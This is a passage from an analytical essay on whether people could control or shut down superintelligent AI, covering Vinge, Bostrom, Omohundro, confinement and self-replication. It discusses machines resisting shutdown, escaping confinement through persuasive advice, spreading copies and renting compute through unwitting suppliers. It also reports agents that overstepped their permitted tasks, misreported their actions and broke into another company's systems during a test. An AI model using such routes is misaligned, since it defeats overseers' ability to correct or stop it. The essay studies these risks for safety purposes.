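Good's condition is also circular, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking the machine itself. A docile machine would give honest instructions, but people would already have most of the control they wanted. A machine that wasn't docile could give bad instructions, and people might not be clever enough to notice. Designers would therefore have to make the machine docile before they could rely on its instructions, and Good doesn't explain in this passage how they would do that.

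Good returned to the problem several times. In 1959, in a passage that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that the machines might bring utopia or exterminate humanity, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he suggested that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. In 1970 he advised people to watch the machines' "motivation" as they watch politicians'. A machine's aims matter more than who owns it, because the United Nations could own the only ultraintelligent machine and still not control it if its aims were wrong.

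### Rabbits did not design humans

Vinge thought Good had not followed his argument to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

The comparison with rabbits is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a more capable being will serve a less capable one just because the less capable one was there first. But rabbits did not design humans. They did not influence what humans want, or test an early human and correct its faults. Engineers can do both with a machine, so the comparison leaves out what Good was relying on.

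A large gap in ability doesn't settle who serves whom, either. Parents are far more capable than a newborn baby, but they get up for it several times a night because they care about it. Who serves whom depends on what the more capable party is trying to achieve, and we can't learn that from the example of the rabbits.

Natural selection would have been a better comparison for Vinge, since it did produce humans. It favoured traits that led to more descendants, yet humans use contraception to have sex without having children. A process that shapes a mind by rewarding certain results can therefore produce a mind that wants something else. Developers train today's neural networks in a roughly similar way, which is a reason for concern. Unlike natural selection, however, developers can plan ahead, test a system and retrain it. The comparison shows only that a machine's aims may differ from what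 its developers intended.

Vinge's own essay contains a reply to the rabbit comparison. He wrote that millions of years of evolution have made people see competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign. He also stressed that people would set the initial conditions, though he compared this to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may not be clear.

### A mistake about values

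In his contribution to the 1998 debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that it would not later change its most fundamental values. He thought it wrong to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and choose some worthier purpose. He wrote that this tendency is at most a law of human psychology, and that a superintelligence need not have a human psychology.

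He gave the example of a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He found this plausible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

A machine's values can be expected to last because it has to judge any new goal by the goal it has now. If the bench machine switched to writing poetry, it would make fewer benches, so by its present standard the switch is a bad choice. The same reasoning applies to a goal that the makers regret. Suppose engineers specify benches by mistake and notice only after the parks are full of benches. The machine now has a reason to stop them from correcting the goal, because a corrected machine would make fewer benches. The stability that Bostrom found reassuring would therefore make an early mistake very hard to reverse.

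Bostrom also suggested that the future might contain a small number of "tracks", each leading to a world arranged to maximize one particular value. The track history follows depends on what influential people want when someone builds the first superintelligence. Most people would lose control even if nobody made a mistake, because the creators' values would shape the future. The creators may lose control too if they later change their minds.

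One objection is that a superintelligent machine would know that nobody wanted a universe full of benches. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) quotes an AI researcher, Richard Loosemore, who called such doomsday scenarios "logically incoherent". He argued that an AI unstable enough to behave like this could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. In the same article, Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), disagrees, arguing that a machine must prefer moral behaviour as well as understand it.

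Soares is right that understanding what people want is different from being motivated to provide it. A confidence trickster understands very well what his victims want, and uses that knowledge to cheat them. Loosemore's objection is stronger against stories in which a machine takes a request absurdly literally, because a system that bad at interpreting requests would also fail at ordinary work, and its makers would probably notice. Mistakes that don't show up in ordinary work are more worrying.

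Mark Waser raised another objection in 2008, arguing that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, so highly capable machines would be less of a threat than others claimed. This may be true among rough equals, who can reward and punish each other, but it is much less convincing for a machine that has little to gain or fear from people.

### Coexistence and succession

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also commented on Vinge in 1998, doubted that a superintelligence would want power. He used the term *Dominant AI* for one that seizes control of every area in which people care about being dominant, and he called the prediction that such an AI would emerge "highly questionable". One of his examples was Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Another was bacteria. Either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what dominance means, and the two mostly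 live in different niches. Superintelligent machines might likewise want something that people don't use. Nielsen called this outcome *Limited AI*, and thought that people might then use the machines much as they have used the penicillin mould.

Vinge agreed that humans and superhumans might coexist, and even that people might mistake a superintelligence for a force of nature. He allowed that the machines might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data can move faster, but added that some "second and third rate superhumans" might remain where people live.

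That is a serious problem for Nielsen's argument. One Feynman who stays out of politics doesn't keep the others out, and one ambitious machine is enough to cause trouble. The example of bacteria is not very comforting either. They have survived alongside humans because they are extremely numerous and reproduce quickly, and people kill them by the billion whenever they get in the way. Nielsen gives good reasons to think that humanity might survive superintelligent machines, but it could survive without controlling them, just as bacteria survive without controlling people.

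Hans Moravec accepted that machines would take over. In his 1988 book, quoted by lukeprog, he wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and that even machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. He still wanted to build them because he thought people had very little choice if their culture was to remain viable. He argued that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the Earth or the sun will expand. A larger, more diverse and more competent culture would have a better chance of surviving such events, and he thought one that grew fast enough might survive forever.

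In this argument, people lose control without any revolt, because machines do more and more things better than people do, as a firm loses its market to better competitors. Vinge summarises a later, gentler scenario of Moravec's in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition prevails everywhere else. That is a soft takeoff, which people would see coming.

The disasters Moravec describes are a weak reason to hurry. The sun will not expand for billions of years, and very large asteroids rarely hit the Earth. Such dangers may be a reason to build intelligent machines eventually, but they leave plenty of time to learn how to control the machines first. His argument also depends on counting the machines' culture as our own. Someone who doesn't would say that passing humanity's culture on to machines does not save it.

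### Writing down what counts as harm

If the danger lies in a mistake about what the machine should do, engineers could try to state more exactly what it must not do. Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried this for software agents in *The First Law of Robotics*. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In their main example, someone tells a *softbot*, or software robot, to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

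Weld and Etzioni defined two kinds of rule. A *dont-disturb* rule names a condition *C* that the agent must never make false. If $W_0$ is the state of the world at the start and $W_j$ is its state after the agent's *j*th action, the rule requires that

$$\text{if } C \text{ holds in } W_0, \text{ then } C \text{ holds in every } W_j$$

A *restore* rule requires only that *C* holds again once the agent has finished. For example, the agent may decompress a file to search it, but must compress it again afterwards. A dont-disturb rule takes priority over the user's orders, which take priority over a restore rule.

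To protect the files, Weld and Etzioni used the condition that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. When the softbot considers deleting a research paper, it checks the effect of this action against the rule and finds that the deletion would break it unless the paper is on tape. In general, it then has four options:

1. It can show that there is no conflict because the action would change nothing, for instance if the file is already gone.
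2. If the harmful effect occurs only under certain conditions, it can make sure those conditions don't hold.
3. It can take another step that makes the action harmless. Here it can copy the paper to tape and then delete it.
4. It can refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The first two don't apply to the paper, so the softbot either makes a copy or leaves the file alone. The check also takes little computation, and the amount depends on the number of effects the action has multiplied by the length of the rule.

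This works only if the agent starts with complete and correct information about the world, nothing else changes that world, and every action has fully predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged these assumptions, described their paper as a "call to arms", and asked whether such rules were the right way to represent harm.

The agent avoids only the harms that someone has written down. For example, the softbot could empty the research paper instead of deleting it. This would free the same space, and the rule as stated allows it because the empty file still exists. EURISKO found gaps like this in the rules of a war game, and a more capable agent would probably find more.

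Asimov's clause about inaction is even harder to turn into a rule. Weld and Etzioni considered a *vigilant* agent, which would prevent people from harming themselves, and expected users to find it "extremely annoying". It might undo work that a person had not finished, or neglect useful tasks to keep searching for dangers. Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* describes an extreme case, in which machines that must serve people, obey them and guard them from harm end up interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising anyone who resists.

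### Would safe machines lose to dangerous ones?

Vinge thought built-in rules would fail for a different reason. He argued that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would then favour the more dangerous machine. According to lukeprog, a writer named Cade described a similar choice in 1966. Cade argued that a government that restricted the information available to its superhuman computer would get worse decisions, while one that did not would in effect hand the nation over to the machine.

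The first half of Vinge's argument is partly true of Weld and Etzioni's softbot. The softbot sometimes has to refuse a task that an unrestricted agent would complete, and it may search much longer for a safe plan or never find one. In other cases the rules speed up its search by leaving fewer plans to consider.

The second half depends on who suffers the harm. Most users would not consider a softbot more capable if it occasionally destroyed their work, and they would pay for one that didn't, so competition would favour the safer machine. Vinge's dilemma is most serious when the user benefits and someone else suffers the harm, or when the harm is so rare that buyers have no experience of it before it happens. An army that expects its computer to win a war might accept risks that no office would.

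### Omohundro's chess robot

The 1990s texts gave no general reason why a machine with a harmless goal would resist its operators. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro supplied one a decade later in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), where he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, whatever their goals. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, is a chess-playing robot.

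A robot that someone has turned off or destroyed plays no more chess. If it chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, it will therefore try to prevent this. It needs neither fear nor a separate wish to live. Omohundro argued in the same way that it would try to improve itself, since better algorithms win more games, and to acquire space, energy and matter, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. It would also protect its goal from changes, which was Bostrom's claim from 1998. (Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. For example, a machine in a conflict might benefit from openly adopting a desire for revenge, because this would deter its opponents.)

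In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) he reduced the case for self-protection to a single sentence, and he reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends. The logic is indeed simple, so any weakness must be in the premises. Let *V* be what the robot expects to achieve if it keeps running and $V_0$ what it expects to achieve if someone turns it off. If resisting succeeds with probability *s* and costs *c*, the robot has a reason to resist when

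$$s\,(V - V_0) > c$$

Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if it doesn't. Resisting has a 10% chance of success and takes as long as playing 20 games. The expected gain is 100 games, more than the 20 it gives up, so it resists. If its goal covers only the three games left this evening, the expected gain is 0.3 games, so it doesn't resist. If its operators want to replace it with a robot that will win just as many games, and its goal is that somebody should win them, then $V$ equals $V_0$ and it has nothing to gain by resisting. Omohundro's conclusion holds for most open-ended goals, but not for every goal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists other goals that would limit a machine's growth and power, such as using as few resources as possible.

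A more serious objection is that a capable machine need not choose its actions in this way. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical post on a Utrecht University site, summarises Omohundro as claiming that, for goal-seeking systems, the goal will always justify the means. Omohundro based that "always" on an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. He argued that a self-improving machine would remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising the expected value of a single *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

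But this kind of consistency doesn't determine what the function contains. A robot can value winning at chess and also give a very large penalty to any plan that involves resisting its operators. Its preferences don't run in a circle, so nobody can exploit it by leading it round one. The penalty makes *c* in the inequality very large, so the robot accepts shutdown. Engineers may find such a robot hard to build, but the economic argument doesn't rule it out. Omohundro described his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which makes them a warning about what happens if designers specify a goal and nothing else.

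The warning still matters because customers want agents that work on long tasks and keep going when they meet an obstacle. Training that rewards persistence makes a system more like the machine Omohundro described, for which an operator's restriction is just another obstacle.

### Control and self-improvement

None of these reasons for losing control requires a machine to improve itself, and self-improvement doesn't guarantee that people will lose control. EURISKO rewrote its own rules, and Lenat kept deleting the ones he thought were wrong. A much faster program could remain just as open to correction if it had sound goals and each new version kept them.

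Self-improvement makes those goals harder to preserve. If each rewrite independently has a 99% chance of leaving them intact, the chance that they survive 100 rewrites is about 37%. Omohundro expected a machine to guard against this by studying itself carefully before making any change. But Nautilus quotes Soares as saying that a machine can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart. So the machine would have much the same problem with its successor that people have with the machine.

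Forbidding a machine to improve itself may not keep it under control. Omohundro argued that if rewriting its own code serves a machine's goals, it will treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve. It might build a second program to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software that it is allowed to change. This argument assumes that the machine puts its goal ahead of the ban, which its designers would be trying to prevent, but it is a good reason not to rely on the ban alone.

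A system that never changes itself can also go beyond its instructions, as the softbot did when it deleted the files. OpenAI had a similar problem more recently with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September 2026 the company said it had shelved the planned October release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back for instructions. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when using them could be unsafe.

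In the reported failures, a model overstepped its permissions during ordinary tasks but did not redesign itself. OpenAI did not lose control of it either, since the company found the problem in testing and decided against the release. But the failures resemble Vinge's dilemma. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Digital Trends adds that Jain finds it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

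Vinge expected competition to settle this trade-off in favour of the more dangerous machine. In this case, OpenAI instead gave up a launch that was only weeks away. One decision by one company is limited evidence, though, especially as the faults were visible before the release. The most worrying fault may be the inaccurate reports, because an operator who gets a false account of what an agent has done can't tell what needs correcting.

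## Could people still reach the plug?

A machine with a reason to prevent its own shutdown also needs a way to do it. In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing considered what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the human species should feel greatly humbled.

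Turing was talking about pride, and his "even if" leaves open whether the switch would work. The computer scientist Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, thinks Turing did not put much faith in it. Another of Turing's talks from that year supports this reading. He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and he expected them to take control at some stage. He didn't explain why the switch would fail, but his phrase "strategic moments" suggests one difficulty, that somebody has to recognise when those moments come.

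Nine years later Wiener (1960) made that difficulty the subject of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that people might lose effective control of machines simply by being slow, even if the machines were no more intelligent than they are, just as a driver may see the danger and start to brake but still hit the wall before the car stops. He was thinking of real programs, some of which could beat their own programmers at checkers (draughts) after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

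Besides reacting too slowly, people may not know that a machine needs to be stopped. Wiener compared people in charge of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no information about their position, so the patients can't stand up. With a machine that handles data faster than its operators can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. Nothing in the factory is faster than a person, so he could have stopped it on any working day, but he didn't have the sales figures.

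### Nineteen thousand years in a locked house

If people might be too slow to stop a machine at large, they could try *confinement*, which means keeping a capable machine in a closed setting with limited contact so that they can use its results safely. Vinge (1993) reported in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the original version of his essay, that Drexler agreed superhuman machines would come soon and threaten the human status quo, but argued that physical confinement or built-in rules could make them safe to use. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", and thought confinement "intrinsically impractical".

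He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He was sure that a prisoner with years to think, by the prisoner's own clock, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

For every week that passes outside, this prisoner has a million weeks, or about 19,000 years, to think. But the speed-up applies only to thinking. Suppose the line into the house carries 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, a second.

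| Time outside | Time to think | Text that can arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 days | 125 characters |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years | 7,500 characters |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 450,000 characters |
| 1 day | 2,700 years | 11 million characters |
| 1 week | 19,000 years | 76 million characters |

If a book has half a million characters, the prisoner receives about 150 books in those 19,000 years, or one every 127 years. For the prisoner, each character takes more than two hours to arrive.

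Extra thinking time is very valuable for searching a program the prisoner already has for flaws, or for working out everything that follows from facts it already knows. If a guard hesitates for a second, the prisoner has twelve days to choose its next word. But it can't learn what the guard is afraid of, or whether its last message worked, just by thinking faster. If the guards read ten messages a day, it can spend about 270 years on each, yet it still learns from only 70 replies a week. Similarly, if a lock has a million possible codes and accepts one attempt a second, trying them all takes nearly twelve days of outside time, however fast the prisoner thinks.

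Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He expected a merely faster human-like mind to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". He also wrote, later in the essay, that a mind whose capacity never grows would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. This suggests an even shorter limit, because at a million times human speed, 3,000 years pass in about 26 hours.

This doesn't save confinement, because the escape Vinge imagined takes only years of the prisoner's time, and ten years pass in just over five minutes. His argument depends much more on the word "advice". People who lock up a capable machine do so because they want something from it, so they have to let its answers out and act on them. The prisoner doesn't need to break down the door if it can persuade someone to open it. (The version of the essay in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* replaces the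 advice with "a way to escape", which loses the best part of the argument.)

The danger of the machine's answers depends on how people check them. If it may send out only mathematical proofs, and a simple program checks each one, nobody has to be persuaded that a proof is correct. Drexler's proposal could work here. It is much weaker for a machine that designs medicines or advises a government, because people can't check those answers without relying on judgement that the machine might influence. The claim that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" is therefore too strong for a machine that answers narrow questions, but about right for a general adviser.

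Today's language models differ from Vinge's prisoner in what they know and how closely they are confined. They absorb an enormous amount of text before anyone confines them, so they know a great deal about software and people in general. Companies mostly don't confine them, because customers want agents that can search the web and write and run programs.

### Who would supply the electricity?

In the 1998 debate, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford doubted the singularity because an escaped machine would still need electricity. He said that any runaway meets a "resistive term", meaning that nothing works perfectly and that failures of power and support will interrupt it. A small group that took off beyond everyone else's view, he argued, would still have to protect its physical needs from "the slings and arrows of outraged humanity", and its command of physical power would depend on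 dealing with the people it had left behind.

In his reply, Vinge was curious how the resistive term would appear, and he accepted that there might be problems nobody had guessed. But he thought some barriers people regard as immutable might be misconceptions. He also disagreed with Benford about dependence, finding it plausible that the new beings "would soon have their own infrastructure" and would not especially need anyone else.

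Benford and Vinge's whole disagreement is over how long "soon" would be, and neither of them estimated it. Benford is right about the start of a runaway, when human industry supplies every chip and every kilowatt, and Vinge may be right about the end. Elsewhere in the same reply, Vinge gave a reason for expecting a short interval. He thought the world was entering an era of "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure, so superior and so easy to install that people would adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. So far this has been truer of software than of the chip factories and power stations that computers depend on, which still take people years to build.

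Another weakness in Benford's argument is that an AI could depend on people without being at their mercy. A criminal gang that rents servers depends on the company that owns them, but the company keeps supplying the gang as long as it doesn't know who the customer is. An AI that could earn or steal money might likewise buy what it needed from suppliers who didn't know what they were supporting, and people couldn't cut it off until they found out which customer it was.

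### Winfield's five conditions and Russell's reply

Other sceptics have argued that a runaway would have to get past too many obstacles, of which the plug is only the last. The science writer Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I*, quotes a 2014 article by Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, who listed what has to happen before there is a problem:

1. People succeed in building an AI equal to a human.
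2. That AI acquires a full understanding of how it works.
3. It succeeds in improving itself to produce a superintelligent AI.
4. The superintelligent AI starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

Winfield concluded that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". Shermer adds that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster.

Winfield gives no probabilities in the passage, and the number of conditions alone doesn't make the outcome improbable. The chance of all five being met is about 3% if each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have been met, and 59% if each has a 90% chance.

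The conditions also affect each other. People can unplug most machines easily, but the last condition concerns a machine that has already made itself superintelligent, which is presumably much more likely than average to avoid shutdown. Other conditions are unnecessary. A system doesn't need to understand itself fully to improve, since developers routinely improve neural networks without fully understanding them. People can also lose control of a system that hasn't improved itself, as the Morris worm showed. Winfield's estimate may be reasonable for the one route he describes, but it leaves out all the others.

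Russell says that perhaps the most common response among AI researchers is that "we can always just switch it off". He answers that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of this and taken steps to prevent it. He argues that people can no more switch such a machine off than they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, by just putting stones on the right squares.

"Put the stones on the right squares" describes winning at Go without giving anyone the ability to win, and "switch it off" may be equally useless advice when an abler opponent is trying to prevent it. But a game of Go normally starts from an empty board, while people would start with an advantage over machines because they own the buildings, the power lines and the chips. A weaker Go player may also begin with extra stones on the board, and with enough of them even a beginner can beat a master. The result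 therefore depends on how large the human head start is and how much of it the machine can remove before anyone reacts.

Russell's argument also passes quickly over the difference between thinking of a countermeasure and being able to use it. A machine in a sealed building might think of many ways to keep running and be unable to carry out any of them. His reply is strongest for a machine with access to the Internet, money and other computers. Such a machine could prepare for a shutdown while behaving perfectly well, so people would have no reason to use the switch while it was within reach and still worked.

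### What a shutdown needs

For a shutdown to end the danger, people must be able to do four things:

- notice that something is wrong and identify the system responsible;
- locate every copy of it that could carry on or start again;
- act before the system has done what they want to prevent;
- deal with any harm that continues after the system stops.

The power switch is a small part of being able to shut down a computer. In 1951 a computer was one machine in one room, so its operators could take for granted that they could reach the switch.

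### Noticing

The former Google chairman Eric Schmidt, whom Shermer also quotes, dismissed the danger by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected that people would then turn the computers off. Vinge, by contrast, had thought in 1993 that the event that set off the singularity would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that their earlier models were all "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

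In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. From 11 to 13 July, agents in this test that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible and then moved to contain them.

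People did notice the attack, as Schmidt expected, but they didn't trace it to its source until nine days after it began. The victim disclosed the attack four days before the company running the agents knew its agents were involved. Something that doubled every day would grow about 500-fold in nine days.

METR's independent investigation of the incident found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. If all 700 worked for the full three days, their combined running time was nearly six years. Running many copies in parallel can therefore give an AI some of the advantage that Vinge's prisoner got from speed, and the copies can also gather information from outside.

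METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring worked, and they do not seem to have been trying to escape for good. That makes the delay more worrying in one respect, since a system trying to stay hidden would presumably be harder to trace. But future delays could be shorter, because OpenAI can watch its agents more closely and it is much easier to look for a kind of failure that has already happened.

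### Locating every copy

Large data centres are easy to find because the power lines and cooling equipment they need show up in satellite images, and their owners and local power companies know where they are. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest data centre running AI, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. If a dangerous system could run only in such places, people could find it by checking a short list of addresses.

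Training the most capable models takes data centres of this size, but running a trained model takes far less. Models differ from one another in their *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. Running one copy of such a model may take one or a few servers, each drawing roughly 10 kilowatts. Colossus 2 has enough power for tens of thousands of such servers, but a single one in an ordinary office building would attract no attention.

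Many developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Xiaomi released the weights of MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026. The company says the model scores 46.3 on the Intelligence Index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, while the best closed model scores 58. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them. It can ask people to delete their copies, but it can't know whether they did.

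People can lose the ability to shut down a model because its makers gave it away, even if the model never resists. A published model isn't a runaway system, because a file does nothing until someone runs it. But if researchers later discovered that it was dangerous, pulling the plug would mean finding everyone who had a copy and getting them to delete it, and some would surely refuse.

A closed model would have to spread by its own efforts. It would need to obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own weights, set up a working copy on another machine and keep that copy running. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures these abilities with 20 groups of tasks. In 15 of the groups, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. When tested only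 on the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in 9 groups. It had more trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.

"At least once in ten attempts" is a generous standard. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time is more likely than not to meet it, since its chance of failing ten times in a row is about 48%. Real replication also requires every step to succeed in the same attempt. With four steps that each have a 60% chance, an attempt works only 13% of the time. Failed attempts may alert someone, but an undetected model can keep trying.

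Later that year the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate of the best models on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. The institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, and it had not seen models try to replicate spontaneously. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the Hugging Face incident shows that agents can break into a real company's systems without anyone asking them to. The 2025 tests are therefore better evidence that the necessary skills were improving quickly than of what models can do now.

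People may not have to find every copy at once. If they remove copies quickly enough to keep the growth factor *k* below 1, the active copies die out. But an unused copy on a forgotten disk can start the spread again later, so people would have to find all of the unused ones.

### Acting in time

Wiener thought people could avoid disaster only if their understanding of their machines developed in step with the machines' performance. He warned that even if people could in principle understand everything a machine did, they might not understand it until long after the machine had finished.

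Engineers have a partial answer, which is to make the shutoff automatic. A fuse cuts off a dangerous current long before anyone could reach a switch, and a data centre could similarly cut off an agent that connects to a forbidden address. This removes the delay of human reaction, but engineers still have to know what to look for. A fuse works because the danger depends on one measurable quantity, the current, and nobody has found a comparable measure for a harmful plan.

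It may be easier to slow the copying of the system's weights. A line that carries one gigabit a second can send a terabyte of weights in about 2.2 hours, so it could carry nearly a hundred copies in the nine days it took OpenAI to trace the attack. If the operators limit all data leaving the building to 10 megabits a second, one copy takes a little over nine days. This gives people time to notice without requiring them to recognise what is leaving, much as delayed neutrons give a reactor's operators time to respond. The limit doesn't help with models whose weights are already public, or with an agent that can do its damage by sending a few short commands.

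How much time people have also depends on where the system is. A company's staff can stop a program in their own data centre within minutes. If it is running on rented machines in ten countries, someone has to contact the companies that own them, convince each one that the request is genuine and perhaps get a court order. Making the program slower to copy therefore helps a shutdown more than making the switch faster, because it keeps the program where one organisation can stop it.

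### Harm that continues afterwards

Stopping a system doesn't undo what it has done. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory can stop the machines but will still have a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat, and three cores melted after the cooling failed.

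An AI agent's actions could continue to have effects after it is shut down. It might have installed ordinary programs on other computers, given people instructions that they go on following, or published information that others can use. Cutting its power ends its ability to adapt and make new plans, which is a large gain, but people then have to find and repair what it left behind. For that they need an accurate record of what the agent did, kept somewhere the agent could not alter it.

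Sometimes the harm will be done before anyone shuts the system down. If an agent has already sent stolen files to a stranger, it makes little difference how quickly its operators turn it off.

### Destroying the machines

If a system had spread beyond the reach of any one operator, governments might consider measures as drastic as the nuclear weapons that Shalizi mentioned in 1994. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, considered exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude, shutting down the Internet worldwide, and deploying specialised AI to fight the rogue AI. He concluded that existing technical tools might not work against a rogue AI that had spread around the world.

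A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an *electromagnetic pulse*, a burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment across a wide area. It would do the most harm to power grids, because long lines pick up the pulse. Such an attack would exploit the rogue AI's dependence on electricity, which Benford pointed out, but it would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps. Data centres usually have their own generators, and some equipment has shielding, so the AI might keep running for days after the grid failed. One explosion would also not be enough to stop a system with copies on several continents.

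Shutting down the Internet would do less physical damage, but no single organisation could do it. Thousands of separate organisations run its parts, and its engineers designed it to keep working when some of them fail. Even a successful shutdown would only stop copies of the program from spreading or communicating. Copies already running would continue, and people trying to distribute a fix would lose the network too, as happened in 1988.

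Specialised AI could at least work as fast as its target. But to reach copies hidden on other people's computers, it would have to get into those computers, spread as widely as its target and make its own decisions. People would then need a way to shut down a second system of the same kind.

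## Would people choose to pull the plug?

Even if people know which AI system is dangerous, can reach every copy of it and have a working switch, somebody still has to decide to use the switch. Vinge argued in 1993 that people would not stop building such machines, because stopping would only hand the technology to a rival. Two years later Theodore Kaczynski, who was then sending mail bombs, argued that people would come to need the machines too much to turn them off.

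### Someone else will build it

Vinge argued that progress towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government understood the threat and lived in deadly fear of it. Advances in automation, he wrote, bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Suppose, for example, that two countries can build the machines, and that each one that builds them adds an independent 10% chance of a disaster in which each country would lose 100. If both build, the chance of disaster is 19%, so each expects to lose 19. If only one builds, each expects to lose 10 from disaster, and the builder also takes an advantage *a* from the other. The table shows what a country can expect from each choice.

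| | The other country builds | The other country stops |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −19 | *a* − 10 |
| It stops | −10 − *a* | 0 |

If *a* is 20, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. It gets −19 instead of −30 if the other builds, and 10 instead of 0 if the other stops. Both therefore build and lose 19, although both would have been better off if neither had built. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it is the situation Vinge had in mind. If *a* is 5, each country does better by stopping, whatever the other does, so they don't need a treaty.

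Vinge's claim that terrified governments would carry on is therefore too strong. A terrified government thinks the disaster far outweighs any advantage, and in this example it stops even if its rival doesn't. But if a single capable rival is unafraid and continues, the cautious country's decision to stop reduces the chance of disaster only from 19% to 10%, and that country also loses its advantage.

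When Vinge writes "merely", he also leaves out the time that stopping can gain. If the leading country stops and the next one is two years behind, people have up to two more years to learn how to control the machine.

### Drifting into dependence

Kaczynski had been an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley before he moved to a cabin in Montana. Over 17 years he murdered three people with bombs and wounded many others. In 1995 he sent a 35,000-word manifesto to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. *The Unabomber's Ethics* records that he threatened to intensify the killings unless someone printed it, and that the FBI recommended printing it in the hope of identifying him.

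His argument about dependence is in paragraph 173 of *Industrial Society and Its Future* (Kaczynski, 1995). It assumes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people, and that people let the machines make their own decisions. Kaczynski did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or the machines to seize it. He expected a drift:

1. Society becomes more complex and machines become more intelligent. People leave more and more decisions to the machines because the machines' decisions bring better results.
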